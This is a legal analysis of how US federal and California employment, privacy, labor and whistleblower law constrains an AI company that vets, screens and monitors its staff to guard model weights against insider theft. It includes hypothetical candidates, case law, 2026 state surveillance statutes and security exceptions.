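The usual measure of adverse impact is the four-fifths guideline in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under this guideline, a group's success rate counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the most successful group's rate. Here, the 40% clearance rate for employees born abroad is about 44% of the other group's 90% rate. To reach four-fifths, the company would have to clear at least 72 of the 100 employees born abroad.

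The gap is also more than seven standard deviations from what chance would produce, well above the two or three that courts generally look for.

"Born abroad" is a crude category, though. Title VII protects people from discrimination based on their particular national origin, and the Uniform Guidelines compare groups by "race, sex, or ethnic group". A lawyer for someone like A would want separate figures for each origin. Suppose 40 of the employees born abroad come from China and the rule flags 36 of them. Their clearance rate is then 10%, compared with 60% for the other employees born abroad.

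A gap is much weaker evidence when the numbers are small. Suppose five candidates born abroad and five born in the United States apply for ten sensitive posts, and the rule clears two of the foreign-born candidates and four of the US-born ones. The ratio of the clearance rates is only 50%, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about a quarter of the time. A company with only a few sensitive posts is therefore harder to sue under this theory, although it would still lose if there were a clear sign of intent.

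The legal risk also depends on what follows a flag. Suppose a flag only starts a conversation, after which the company clears 55 of the 60 flagged employees born abroad and all ten of the other flagged employees. The final pass rates are then 95% and 100%, which removes most of the legal problem.

### Federal enforcement since April 2025

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025). The order directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability, including under Title VII, and to review their pending cases. The EEOC later stopped investigating such claims, according to Epstein Becker Green.

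In a June 2026 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel went further and called the EEOC's approach unconstitutional because it pushes employers to consider race in order to keep their numbers balanced. In the office's view, a practice only has to be "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose to meet the statute's "business necessity" standard, and background checks are presumptively job-related.

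Former leaders of the federal employment agencies replied that Supreme Court decisions allow courts to enforce the disparate-impact rules as written. Husch Blackwell reports that they also criticized the opinion for relying on a concurrence by Justice Antonin Scalia that no other justice joined.

The EEOC is withdrawing other federal guidance too. In October 2026 it voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on applicants' criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). It also plans to drop its part of the Uniform Guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the government's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, though other agencies could keep applying their versions.

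None of this repeals Title VII, because a president cannot cancel a statute by executive order. Courts also don't have to follow the Justice Department's reading. A rejected candidate can still sue if the EEOC does nothing. The candidate could win the job and back pay, but not compensatory or punitive damages, which Title VII reserves for intentional discrimination. Section 1981 and section 1324b would not help, because both require intent. In *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray Area'*, Maurer (2026) reports that experts advise employers to keep measuring the impact of their hiring practices.

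California's law is the larger risk for the company in San Francisco. The executive order directed the attorney general to look for grounds to override state disparate-impact rules, but it does not itself override any. Under the state's regulations, a practice with a disparate impact must be necessary, not merely helpful, for the safe and efficient operation of the business. It must also serve an overriding legitimate purpose and actually achieve it.

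### Ten posts or a thousand engineers

Suppose the company applies its foreign-contacts rule to ten posts whose holders can copy the weights. It can show that one theft would be irreversible and could cost it billions of dollars. It would also need evidence that the ties it counts raise the risk of theft, such as past cases in which a foreign state paid employees to steal technology or threatened their families. A statistical study of its own staff would not help, because the company has probably never caught a spy. It could start with the research behind the clearance guidelines, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) has reviewed, but would have to explain why findings about government staff apply to AI researchers.

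An employee would probably also propose an alternative, such as requiring two people to approve any copying of the weights. That would protect against thieves of every background and have no disparate impact. The company could reply that it needs both measures, because two-person approval of copying does not stop someone who is authorized to change the training code from sabotaging it. With ten posts and a careful review of each flag, the company would have a reasonable chance of winning.

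The rule is much harder to justify for a thousand engineers who have no access to the weights. If half of them were born abroad and the rates in the example held, the rule would flag 350 people. Even if one of them were a spy, nearly all the others would be innocent. The company also already uses the obvious alternative, which is to keep these engineers away from the weights. The rule might be lawful under the Justice Department's reading of Title VII, but it would probably be unlawful in California.

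### The parents of candidate A

The company may ask A any question that it may lawfully ask every candidate for the post. It could ask, "Has a foreign government or state-funded institution paid you in the past five years?" and "Has anyone abroad pressed you for information about your work?" It could also ask whether a close relative works for a foreign government, military or intelligence service. Questions about family carry more legal risk, but this one is much narrower than asking where A's parents live. If they are retired teachers in Chengdu, A can truthfully answer no.

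Asking everyone the same questions does not protect the company if it investigates only A's answers. Suppose A and the candidate from Ohio both report consulting fees from a Chinese university. The company interviews A for two hours and searches for A's relatives online, but doesn't follow up with the other candidate. If it then rejects A, the difference in treatment would be A's best evidence of intentional discrimination.

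The company should decide which answers lead to follow-up before it reads any of them, and record what it does in each case. It should also judge each tie by what it involves. A mother who works as a nurse in a state hospital is technically a government employee, but that is weak evidence about A.

If A reports after starting work that an official has visited A's parents and asked about the company's models, the company has a specific reason to investigate. It would have the same reason if the official had visited an employee's family in Ohio. The company could pause A's access while it looks into the threat and keep A on full pay. Dismissing A for reporting the visit would give other employees in that position good reason not to report.

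## Monitoring staff at work

Once A, B or C has started the job, the company can learn more by watching what they do than from any questionnaire. It has the most freedom to monitor staff on its own computers and accounts, somewhat less in its buildings, and very little on their own phones or in their lives outside work. Federal law mostly lets an employer read what passes through its own systems. California adds a right to privacy that binds private companies, and in 2027 it will begin to limit how those companies use AI to judge their staff.

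Several AI companies already monitor their staff closely, often to find leaks. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* relays a report by The Information that OpenAI's security team feeds news articles about the company into a custom version of ChatGPT with access to internal documents and employees' Slack and email messages. The system looks for files or channels that contain the published information and shows who could open them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. Meta confirmed in February 2025 that it had dismissed about 20 people for leaking. That July, Business Insider reported that xAI had told staff who train its chatbot to install Hubstaff, in some cases on their own computers. Hubstaff can record which websites and applications a person uses.

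The companies are also hiring people to do this work. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026) cites a count by the data firm Revelio Labs showing that OpenAI's hiring for insider-threat jobs rose from 9 in 2025 to 22 in 2026. In one advertisement, for a senior investigator with a base salary of up to $500,000, OpenAI asks for experience with software that collects security logs from across the company, detects sensitive data leaving it, and flags people who start behaving unusually.

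### Company systems and accounts

Two federal statutes protect private messages. The Wiretap Act forbids using a device to intercept phone calls, private conversations or electronic messages, and the charge against the former OpenAI engineer follows its wording. The Stored Communications Act covers messages that have already arrived, such as old emails on a server. Both have exceptions that let an employer read most of what its staff write on company accounts.

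The Wiretap Act permits an interception if one party to the communication has agreed to it, so an employee's signature on a monitoring policy is often enough. But the policy has to cover the monitoring the employer does. In *Watkins v. L.M. Berry* (1983), a company had told its telephone sales staff that it listened to sales calls. A supervisor listened to a personal call in which an employee talked with a friend about a job interview. A federal appeals court held that the employee had agreed only to the monitoring of sales calls, and that the company should have stopped listening once it knew the call was personal.

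The Act also lets a communications provider intercept messages when necessary to run its service or protect its rights or property. A company has a good claim to this exception if it scans outgoing traffic for copies of its model weights, but a poor one if a manager sets up a live feed of B's messages out of curiosity. If a company unlawfully intercepts someone's messages, that person can sue for at least $10,000.

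Under the Stored Communications Act, a service provider may authorize access to messages stored on its service. In *Fraser v. Nationwide Mutual Insurance* (2003), an insurer suspected one of its agents of approaching competitors and searched his email on its own server. The appeals court found no violation. If an outside firm such as Slack hosts the messages, the employer must rely on its rights as the account's administrator and on its employees' consent.

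Neither exception covers a personal account that an employee opens at work. In *Pure Power Boot Camp v. Warrior Fitness* (2008), a gym owner found a former employee's login details saved on an office computer and used them to read his private email. The gym had warned staff in its policy to expect no privacy on its equipment, but a federal judge in New York held that this warning did not authorize the owner to access accounts stored elsewhere.

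The employer's best justification for monitoring its own systems is that thieves have to use them. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026 of stealing AI secrets, copied text from internal files into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. The engineer in the OpenAI case may also have left traces on company systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), prosecutors allege that before planting the recorder, the engineer used a productivity tool to ask repeatedly about the company's building addresses, meeting rooms, room capacities and calendars. The full list would help an investigator who already had a suspect, but any new employee might ask one of those questions, so software looking for suspicious questions would probably flag many innocent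 employees.

### California's constitutional right to privacy

California voters added a right to privacy to the state constitution in 1972. In *Hill v. NCAA* (1994), Stanford athletes challenged drug tests by the private association that runs college sports. The state supreme court held that the right binds private organizations as well as the government, but it upheld the tests.

Under *Hill*, a person must show a legally protected privacy interest, a reasonable expectation of privacy in the circumstances, and a serious invasion of privacy. The organization can reply that it had a legitimate reason. The person can then argue that a less intrusive method would have worked.

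The California Supreme Court applied these ideas to an office in *Hernandez v. Hillsides, Inc.* (2009). Hillsides ran a home for abused children in Pasadena. Its computer specialist found that somebody was viewing pornography late at night on at least two computers, including one in an office shared by two clerical workers. The director did not suspect the two women, who had gone home by then. Without telling them, he set up a hidden camera and a motion detector in their office. He connected the equipment to a monitor on three nights in three weeks and disconnected it each morning. It never caught anyone, and the women eventually found it.

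The court unanimously ruled for Hillsides because it had a serious reason for the surveillance and had kept it narrow. A jury could still have found that the hidden camera intruded on the women's reasonable expectations of privacy, even though it never recorded them. Hillsides had told them in a policy to expect no privacy when using company computers, but had given them no reason to expect a camera behind a closed door. The Los Angeles Times' *Court rules employer did not violate workers’ privacy* reported that the court did not mean to encourage employers to watch staff secretly.

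An AI company could probably defend pointing a hidden camera for a week at a server rack that someone had tampered with. Hidden cameras in every researcher's office for a year would be much harder to defend, however valuable the model weights, because they would record hundreds of people the company had no reason to suspect.

### Premises

California courts have generally allowed even hidden cameras in open work areas, but not in restrooms or changing rooms, according to Law360's *Hernandez V. Hillsides* (2009). An AI company can easily justify visible cameras and badge readers around the rooms where people handle model weights, since these deter theft, help identify a thief afterwards, and protect honest staff from suspicion.

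Section 632 of California's Penal Code forbids using a device to record or listen in on a confidential conversation unless everyone in it agrees. A conversation is confidential if someone in it can reasonably expect that nobody is recording or overhearing it. Each person recorded can sue for $5,000 per violation. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), the state supreme court applied this rule to calls between clients in California and a brokerage office in Georgia, where the law requires only one party's consent. A company's Texas office therefore can't secretly record its calls with people in San Francisco.

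This limits how a company may respond to a hidden recorder like the one at OpenAI. OpenAI could have put a camera without audio in the conference room to see who came back, and *Hernandez* would have supported this because the company was responding to a specific incident and watching only one room. A hidden microphone could have exposed the company's security staff to the same kind of charge as the engineer. Even an AI notetaker in a meeting room needs the consent of everyone present, including visitors who never signed the staff policy.

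The complaint in the OpenAI case, as Bot Mutiny summarizes it, alleges that the engineer left a bag unattended in another room on October 5, and that security staff opened it and found his wallet, his ID and a second recorder. No California statute bans searching a bag at work, so the constitutional test would apply. An unattended bag, five days after someone had found a listening device, is about as good a reason to search as a company could have. Routine searches at the exit are also defensible if the company announces them, but they can cost money. In *Frlekin v. Apple* (2020), the state supreme court held that Apple had to pay hourly store workers for the time they spent waiting for bag checks.

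### Personal devices

The company may ban personal phones from the room where staff handle the weights. It may also refuse to put work email on C's phone unless C installs software that keeps work data separate and can erase it remotely. The company has a strong justification for controlling the work data but a weak one for controlling anything else on the phone. Searching C's photographs or private messages without permission would expose the company to a privacy claim and could break federal or state computer-access laws. Employers also cannot legally demand passwords to personal social media accounts.

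An employer's monitoring policy can cover a company computer that an employee uses at home. In *TBG Insurance Services v. Superior Court* (2002), a California appeals court held that an executive who had signed such a policy could not reasonably expect his use of the computer at his house to be private, even though his family used it too.

If a company requires monitoring software on an employee's own computer, the program may capture a spouse's banking or a child's homework, even though neither has signed any agreement. An AI company with the money for a training run can afford to provide work laptops instead.

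### Life outside work

An employer has the strongest reason to look into an employee's life outside work when something there is specifically linked to the job, such as a second job at a competitor or a stranger who keeps asking the employee about unreleased models. The employer may require staff to report both, and it may read what they post publicly.

Section 637.7 of the Penal Code bars anyone from tracking a person's movements with a device attached to a vehicle unless the vehicle's owner or lessee has agreed. The company may therefore put a tracker in its own van, but not on B's car unless B agrees. The section applies less clearly to phone applications, but the privacy right still covers them. In 2015 Myrna Arias, a saleswoman in California, sued an employer that had dismissed her after she deleted an application that she said tracked her day and night. The case ended without a ruling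 on whether the tracking was lawful.

Hewlett-Packard's 2006 investigation is the best-known example of a leak hunt that went too far. Its investigators impersonated directors and journalists to get their phone records and find out which director was talking to the press. The company paid $14.5 million to settle with California's attorney general, and Congress made it a federal crime to obtain phone records this way. A company that hires an outside firm to monitor its staff may also have to follow the rules on background reports.

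### Staff data and automated decisions

The California Consumer Privacy Act has covered employees since 2023. A large employer must tell staff what data it collects and why, and may collect only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose. Employees can ask for a copy of their data, including badge records and login histories, though the company may withhold trade secrets and other people's information. They can also correct mistakes and ask the company to delete their data, but it may keep what it needs for security.

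Regulations under the Act took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments*. Argento, Gordon and Ray explain in *California's Long-Awaited Final Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Create New Compliance Challenges* that the rules on automated employment decisions apply from January 1, 2027. An employer that lets software make a major decision about someone, such as a dismissal, will have to give notice beforehand, explain how it used the software if the person asks, and in some cases let them opt out.

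These duties apply only if the software replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. Morgan Lewis (2025) explains that a human reviewer must know how to interpret the output, actively review it, and have the authority to change the decision. A security officer who approves 300 alerts an hour without opening the files would not meet this standard.

Employers also have to assess the privacy risks of some monitoring even if a human makes every decision. The National Law Review describes extra duties for profiling people through systematic observation, such as Wi-Fi tracking or video. Software that uses employees' daily behavior to estimate their reliability would fall under this rule. Companies must start submitting their assessments to the state in April 2028, according to Mondaq.

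### The 2026 workplace surveillance laws

California's legislators have tried for two years to regulate workplace monitoring, with modest results. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on automated management, objecting that it "imposes unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using harmless tools (veto message, quoted in HR Dive). On September 30, 2026, he signed a narrower version, SB 947, along with two bills on surveillance.

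Unions got seven of the nine AI bills they had pushed for (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*), but legislators had already narrowed the surveillance bills. AB 1331 originally covered break rooms, locker rooms and cafeterias (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 1331*). The signed text covers only bathrooms, where the employer may still check badges as people enter and leave (GovBuddy, 2026, *AB 1331*). Two broader bills did not pass. AB 1221 failed in February 2026 (LegiScan, *CA AB1221*), and SB 238's author canceled its hearing in July (LegiScan, *CA SB238*).

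AB 1883 matters more to a security team. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) bars employers from using an AI surveillance tool to recognize or predict an employee's emotional state. Software that reads Slack messages for signs of anger would probably be illegal, though a company might want it because resentment is a common motive for sabotage. A tool that flags someone for downloading 10,000 files at midnight would not be illegal, because it doesn't infer emotions. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described an earlier version that also barred employers from inferring who was engaging in legally protected activity, but the final law leaves that out. AB 1331 and AB 1883 set no starting date, so they should take effect on January 1, 2027.

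SB 947, which takes effect on July 1, 2027, restores part of the lost protection (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 947*, 2026). Employers may not use an automated system to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and then act against them. They also may not use one to infer an employee's protected status, which includes national origin, or discipline or dismiss anyone based solely on an automated score. If a score is the main reason for discipline or dismissal, a person must corroborate it with other evidence, and the employee must receive written notice.

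Suppose the company's software gives an employee a risk score of 92 out of 100 for logging in at 3 a.m. and opening files from another team's project. If a reviewer finds that a training run had crashed and the employee's manager had asked for help, the company may not use the score to discipline the employee. If the reviewer instead finds that the employee copied the files to a private drive, the company can act on that evidence and has little need for the score.

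The law excludes firewalls and tools that manage who can log in, so a system that blocks suspicious logins can work as before. It is less clear whether suspending C's access for a month is a "disciplinary" decision. All three new laws exempt some work under federal security contracts. Civil penalties are at most $500 per violation, a small sum for a frontier AI company, but officials can also ask a court for an order and punitive damages.

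### New York and Illinois

New York requires employers that monitor phone, email or internet use to tell new staff in writing and get an acknowledgment. They must also post a notice where staff can see it. The maximum fine is $500 for a first offense and $3,000 for a third, and only the state attorney general can enforce the law.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to get a written release before collecting a fingerprint, an iris scan or a face scan. The company must first explain in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long. It must also publish a policy on destroying the data. Employees can sue for $1,000 for a careless violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, without showing any harm. Legislators amended the Act in 2024 so that an employee who scans a finger repeatedly can recover only once.

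### What a signed policy covers

Suppose that on their first day, A, B and C each sign a policy that reads, "The company may monitor all use of its systems." The signature helps the company more with some monitoring practices than with others.

| Practice | Does the signature cover it? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Logging every prompt to an internal model | Almost certainly | Who may read the logs, and for what purpose |
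| Biometric doors | Not clearly | Notice of the biometric data in California, a separate written release in Illinois |
| Keystroke capture | Only in part | Personal passwords and private messages |
| An AI system that scores each employee's risk | Very little | The rules on automated decisions, which a signature cannot waive |

Prompt logging is the easiest form of monitoring to defend. An employee who types a question into the company's model is sending it to the company, so the company is a party to the exchange and may keep a record. The company also has good reasons to keep one, including the need to know whether a model has given export-controlled information to a foreign employee. But people also ask chatbots about their health, their divorces and whether their boss is breaking the law, so the monitoring policy should explicitly mention prompts, and the company should restrict who can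 search them.

Biometric doors have little to do with the use of computer systems, so the company should describe them separately. California has no general ban on them, and even the stricter early version of AB 1883 would have let employers use facial recognition to open secure areas. However, section 1051 of the Labor Code makes it a crime to require fingerprints or photographs as a condition of employment in order to pass them to a third party who could use them against the employee. The company should therefore be careful about sharing its door data with an outside security vendor.

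Keystroke capture is riskier because it records everything a person types, including text they delete before sending. In *Rene v. G.F. Fishers* (2011), a store in Indiana recorded the passwords an employee typed for her personal email and bank accounts, and managers used them to access the accounts. The judge dismissed the Wiretap Act claim because the software captured keystrokes between the keyboard and the computer rather than a message in transit, but let the Stored Communications Act claim proceed. Courts disagree about whether capturing keystrokes this way violates the Wiretap Act, and California's privacy right would apply in either case. Employers can usually identify someone stealing files by logging file transfers, which does not require capturing passwords.

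An employee's signed consent makes little difference for risk scores, because employees cannot waive their rights under the California Consumer Privacy Act, and only a union contract that meets certain conditions can waive SB 947. In a dispute, the company would have to show how the scoring system works and what the human reviewer did.

### Joint action over working conditions

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together over pay or working conditions, even if they have no union. It covers most researchers, whatever their citizenship, but not supervisors. An employer may not spy on this activity or give staff the impression that it is doing so.

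If 40 engineers use a Slack channel to compare salaries, the security team may keep logging it like any other channel. The team is not allowed to assign someone to look through it for the organizers' names, or to set its software to flag the word "union". CBS News notes that AI tools can already pick out keywords related to personal complaints. In December 2020, the National Labor Relations Board's regional office accused Google of unlawfully watching employees who were organizing. The accusation was not a ruling, but it shows how an investigation into who opened which documents can turn into a labor case.

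AI staff often object to what their company builds, and it is not always clear whether the law protects these objections. A petition against unpaid weekend work is clearly protected, but one against selling models to the military may not be, because the complaint concerns the customer. The signatories would have a better argument if they objected to having to do the military work themselves.

In a 2022 memo, the board's general counsel proposed treating very intrusive monitoring as presumptively illegal. Her acting successor withdrew it in February 2025. The memo was never binding, and the ban on spying long predates it.

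### Whistleblowers

California's frontier AI safety law, SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some of the staff most likely to notice a serious danger. Their employer may not prevent or punish their reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague in a similar role who can investigate. To be protected, they need reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53's safety rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. The statute defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

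This protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other staff must rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects anyone in California who reports a suspected violation of the law to the government or to a manager. It also applies if the employer believes someone has reported a violation or might report one. A recruiter who learns that a model is dangerous, but has no reason to think the company has broken a law, has little protection under either statute.

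Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company. Keystroke capture could identify the person reporting, as could a prompt log if they used an internal model to help write the report. The company should exclude the reporting form from its monitoring and tell staff that it has done so.

Neither statute protects a leak to a journalist. A company may therefore look for the person who gave an unreleased product plan to a newspaper, as OpenAI reportedly does with a custom version of ChatGPT. But the same search can also uncover a lawful report.

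### A leak search that finds a report to a regulator

Suppose a newspaper publishes an internal memo showing that an AI company shortened the safety tests for a new model. The security team searches company email for anyone who sent the memo outside the company. It finds that a week earlier, an employee sent it to the California attorney general with a note alleging that the company had violated its own published safety framework, which SB 53 requires large developers to follow.

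The search was probably lawful because A used a company account and finding the newspaper's source is a legitimate purpose. SB 53 protects A's report if A's job includes assessing safety risks, and section 1102.5 protects it in any case because A alleges a violation of the law. A confidentiality agreement does not remove these protections. Federal law also protects a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official solely to report a suspected violation.

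The team should stop reading and pass the email to a lawyer who has no say over A's job. It should not tell A's manager, because a manager who does not know about the report cannot punish A for it. The lawyer should also not tell any executive the report accuses, even if the security team normally answers to that person. The team can then keep looking for the newspaper's source without using the report.

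The report shows only that A took the memo to an authority that the law provides for. Many others may have had a copy, so the report is not a good reason to treat A as the main suspect. If the team searched A's messages more thoroughly than the others' because of the report, that would be good evidence of retaliation.

Suppose the team finds separate proof, in the same search it ran on everyone, that A also sent the memo to the reporter. The company may discipline A for that. But if A claimed retaliation, A would need to show only that the report to the attorney general contributed to the decision. The company would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. Its case would be strong if it had dismissed earlier leakers who had reported nothing, and weak if it had only warned them. California also presumes retaliation if an employer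 acts against an employee within 90 days of a protected report, though the employer can rebut this.

The company could avoid much of this by having the search software set aside messages to regulators and lawyers before anyone reads the results. It should never try to identify a whistleblower. In 2016 Jes Staley, then chief executive of the British bank Barclays, had its security team try to identify the author of anonymous letters about a colleague he had hired. The team failed, but British regulators fined Staley about £640,000, and New York regulators fined the bank $15 million. AI companies have no regulator with the same rules, but a San Francisco jury would probably take a similar view of the motive.

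### Monitoring one nationality

After the arrest at OpenAI, a nervous company might monitor its Saudi employees, including B, more closely. Each monitoring tool could be lawful under the Wiretap Act, and B may have signed the policy. But discrimination law would still apply, whatever the tool, because the company would be choosing whom to monitor by national origin.

B would have to show some harm. Secret monitoring that led to nothing might not be enough, but discipline would be enough, and selective monitoring tends to lead to discipline. Suppose a company employs 100 Chinese citizens and 1,000 other people, and 4% of each group break a rule by sending a work file to a personal account. The company checks the logs of all the Chinese citizens and one in ten of the others, and finds about four offenders in each group. A manager who compared four out of 100 with four out of 1,000 would conclude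 that Chinese staff were ten times as likely to break the rule, when the only difference was the share of each group that the company had checked.

Relying on nationality also weakens the company's defense to a privacy claim, because a shared nationality is not evidence of anything B has done. Hillsides won partly because it had evidence that someone was misusing particular computers, and it set up its camera only where that had happened.

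A company can base its monitoring on what staff can access. It may log every action by everyone who can copy the model weights, and look more closely at an employee who downloads files that their work does not require. It may also check that an employee has not opened a chip design for which they need an export license. That gives the company a reason to watch the design's access log, but not to read the employee's email.

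## Security exceptions and who can invoke them

Several of these laws contain a security exception, a clause that lifts a legal limit where national security requires it. Nearly all of these exceptions depend on government action, such as requiring a clearance or giving a test itself, so a company cannot use them just because its model weights are valuable.

### Five exceptions compared

| Exception | What it permits | Who must act |
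|---|---|---|
| Title VII, section 703(g) | Refusing to hire, or dismissing, someone who has not met a security requirement for the post | The federal government, through a security program under a statute or executive order |
| Employee Polygraph Protection Act | Lie detector tests of certain contractors' staff | The federal government, which must give the test itself |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | Acting on a background report before giving the person a copy | The head of a federal agency, by a written finding |
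| California's Fair Employment and Housing Act (FEHA) | Decisions based on "applicable security regulations" that the Act would otherwise forbid | The United States or the State of California, by regulation |
| California's cannabis rule | Asking about past cannabis use and acting on the answer | The federal government, by requiring a background investigation or clearance for the post |

None of the five covers the research post that A, B and C want, because no government has set a security requirement for it.

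Section 703(g) matters most for hiring. In *Toy v. Holder* (2013), the Fifth Circuit quoted its main condition, that the post or access to the premises must be subject to a "requirement imposed in the interest of the national security". The person must also have failed to meet that requirement.

Suppose the San Francisco company also has a Pentagon contract, and one job under it requires a Secret clearance. If the government refuses A a clearance, the company may give the job to someone else without having to defend the refusal under Title VII. But if the company never puts A forward because A was born in China, a court would probably not let it use A's lack of a clearance as a defense, since the company caused it. In *Pre-Employment Inquiries and Security/Background Checks for Certain Religious or Ethnic Groups*, the EEOC accepts that some contractors must require clearances, but warns employers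 not to single out groups such as Muslims or Arabs for heightened checks.

The exception also applies only to Title VII. FEDmanager's *Sixth Circuit Rules National Security Exemption Inapplicable to Rehabilitation Act* describes a ruling that the exception does not cover claims under the disability law for federal employers. A company that rejected someone over a medical condition would therefore need a different defense.

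The statute limits the credit-reporting exception for "national security investigations" to official inquiries into whether a person may have access to classified information, or whether someone has lost or compromised such information. Even a federal agency could not use the exception to vet a researcher for access to unclassified commercial weights. An agency that uses it must normally give the person a copy of the report once the investigation ends, though it may black out classified details.

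California's "security regulations" clause requires an actual regulation, so a company's security manual does not qualify. Neither does an industry standard such as the SL5 Task Force's draft, however closely it resembles government practice. The exception in Section 1324b, the immigration statute on citizenship discrimination, is slightly broader because it also covers a requirement in a government contract.

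### The Navy mailroom case

In the Eleventh Circuit case *Polkey v. Transtecs Corporation* (2005), a contractor tried to use the government's exception. Transtecs ran the mailroom at the Pensacola Naval Air Station in Florida. Sabrina Polkey, who supervised the mailroom, came back after closing time and found fourteen opened Christmas cards in a wastebasket. She called her own supervisor, who found a clerk's pay stub in the same wastebasket but still arranged polygraph tests for all six employees.

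The clerk took the test, and the examiner reported signs of deception when he denied opening the mail. The supervisor then encouraged the others to take the test to clear their names, but they refused. Less than a week later the company dismissed Polkey, ostensibly for allowing deliveries through the back door.

Transtecs argued that the national defense exemption covered it because its Pentagon contract called for a "secret" clearance. The court ruled that the exemption covers only tests by the federal government. It also held that asking Polkey to take a test broke the law even though she never took one. The exemption for investigating a loss did not apply, because the supervisor admitted that he no longer had reason to suspect her. Polkey settled her claim over the dismissal, and the two sides agreed on nominal damages for the request.

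An AI company with a Pentagon contract could not give its staff lie detector tests, but the government might be able to. Under Justia's *29 U.S.C. § 2006* (2024), the Act does not stop federal counterintelligence officers from testing "any employee of any contractor" of the Defense Department. Unlike the FBI exemption, this one is not limited to people working on the agency's contract, so read literally it would cover a recruiter at a company that sells the Pentagon a chatbot.

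The test must serve a counterintelligence purpose, which the Code of Federal Regulations defines as protection against threats such as espionage, sabotage and terrorism. Investigating a theft of model weights for a foreign state would qualify. The exemption only lifts the ban on testing. It does not require an employee to take the test, and it does not clearly allow the company to punish one who refuses.

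### When a company's own view is enough

A company's own view of national security is never enough to invoke the five exceptions in the table, but it can be enough for some other security-related exceptions.

The polygraph law's exemption for firms that supply guards, however, lets them test some job applicants without a request from any agency. The Labor Department's rules still determine which sites matter enough to national security for the exemption to apply. In 2009 the department told its staff that it was changing how it applied the exemption to guards working for air cargo companies (Passantino, 2009, *Application of the Employee Polygraph Protection Act (EPPA) to Security Personnel*).

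A company's security concerns also count under many ordinary legal tests, as long as it can support them with evidence. For example, an employer can use California's exception for credit checks on staff with access to trade secrets without any agency's approval, and a judge in a privacy case will consider what the company was trying to protect.

For many precautions, such as two-person approval for copying the weights, the company needs no exception at all.

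### What the law requires of nuclear plants

Companies that run nuclear power plants are the best example of private employers that vet staff because the law requires them to. Under 10 CFR 73.56, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule, a plant's operator must have high assurance that everyone with unescorted access to protected areas is trustworthy and reliable. The rule requires a background investigation, a psychological assessment and continuing observation of behavior.

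An AI company in California could copy some of these steps by choice, but not all.

| Step at a nuclear plant | Could the AI company copy it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Checking identity, past jobs and references | Yes | It must follow the rules on background reports if it uses an outside firm |
| Checking credit history | Yes, for posts with access to trade secrets | California forbids it for most other posts |
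| Checking fingerprints against FBI records | No | A federal statute opens these records to nuclear operators but not to AI companies |
| Making staff report arrests | Only in part | California restricts questions about arrests that did not lead to a conviction |
| Psychological assessment of new staff | Not before an offer, and afterwards only if related to the job | Disability law |
| Repeating the assessment for staff in certain jobs | Not as a routine | Disability law requires a job-related reason |
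| Training staff to notice and report worrying behavior | Mostly | It may not target people by origin or watch them for organizing |

Psychological assessment is the clearest difference between nuclear operators and other private employers. The NRC requires a standardized personality test and, for some people, an interview with a psychologist or psychiatrist. Rent-A-Center lost in court for using such a test to decide promotions. A nuclear operator has a defense that Rent-A-Center lacked, because the regulations under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) allow an employer to defend an action on the ground that another federal law requires it.

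In *McNelis v. Pennsylvania Power & Light* (2017), an armed guard at a nuclear plant lost his access to the site after an evaluation found him unfit for duty. The company dismissed him, and he sued under the Americans with Disabilities Act. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, ruled for the company because Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules legally required him to have access to do his job. An AI company that dismissed a guard after the same evaluation would itself have to prove that he could not do the job safely.

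Courts defer even more when the government makes the assessment. In *Foote v. Moniz* (2014), an applicant for a post in an Energy Department nuclear program alleged race discrimination after a psychologist evaluated him and he did not get the post. The appeals court in Washington, DC, would not review the decision under Title VII, reasoning that the government had authorized the psychologist to make such security judgments. A psychologist working for an AI company has no comparable authority.

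The nuclear rule also protects the people it covers. An operator that denies someone access must tell them why, let them add information, and have uninvolved managers review the decision. An AI company that copied only the checks would leave out these protections against mistakes.

### Classified contracts

Classified work is one way an AI company can come under government authority. The company first needs a facility clearance, a federal decision that the company itself may access classified information. A government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor the company. Officials examine who owns it. Its most senior manager, its security officer and the head of its insider threat program all need personal clearances. The company must then report adverse information about its cleared staff to the government.

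The clearance requirement for classified work is unusual because it covers someone at the top of the company. An executive who hoped to use a model to seize power would have to pass the same kind of investigation as an engineer on the contract. But an executive who failed the investigation could still control the company's commercial models, because the company could give up its classified work or name someone else as its senior manager for clearance purposes.

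Classified contracts also don't cover most researchers, who need no clearance to work on commercial weights. They would cover more people if an agency commissioned a model trained on classified data. The government could classify that model's weights, and C could then be excluded from the project for not being a US citizen.

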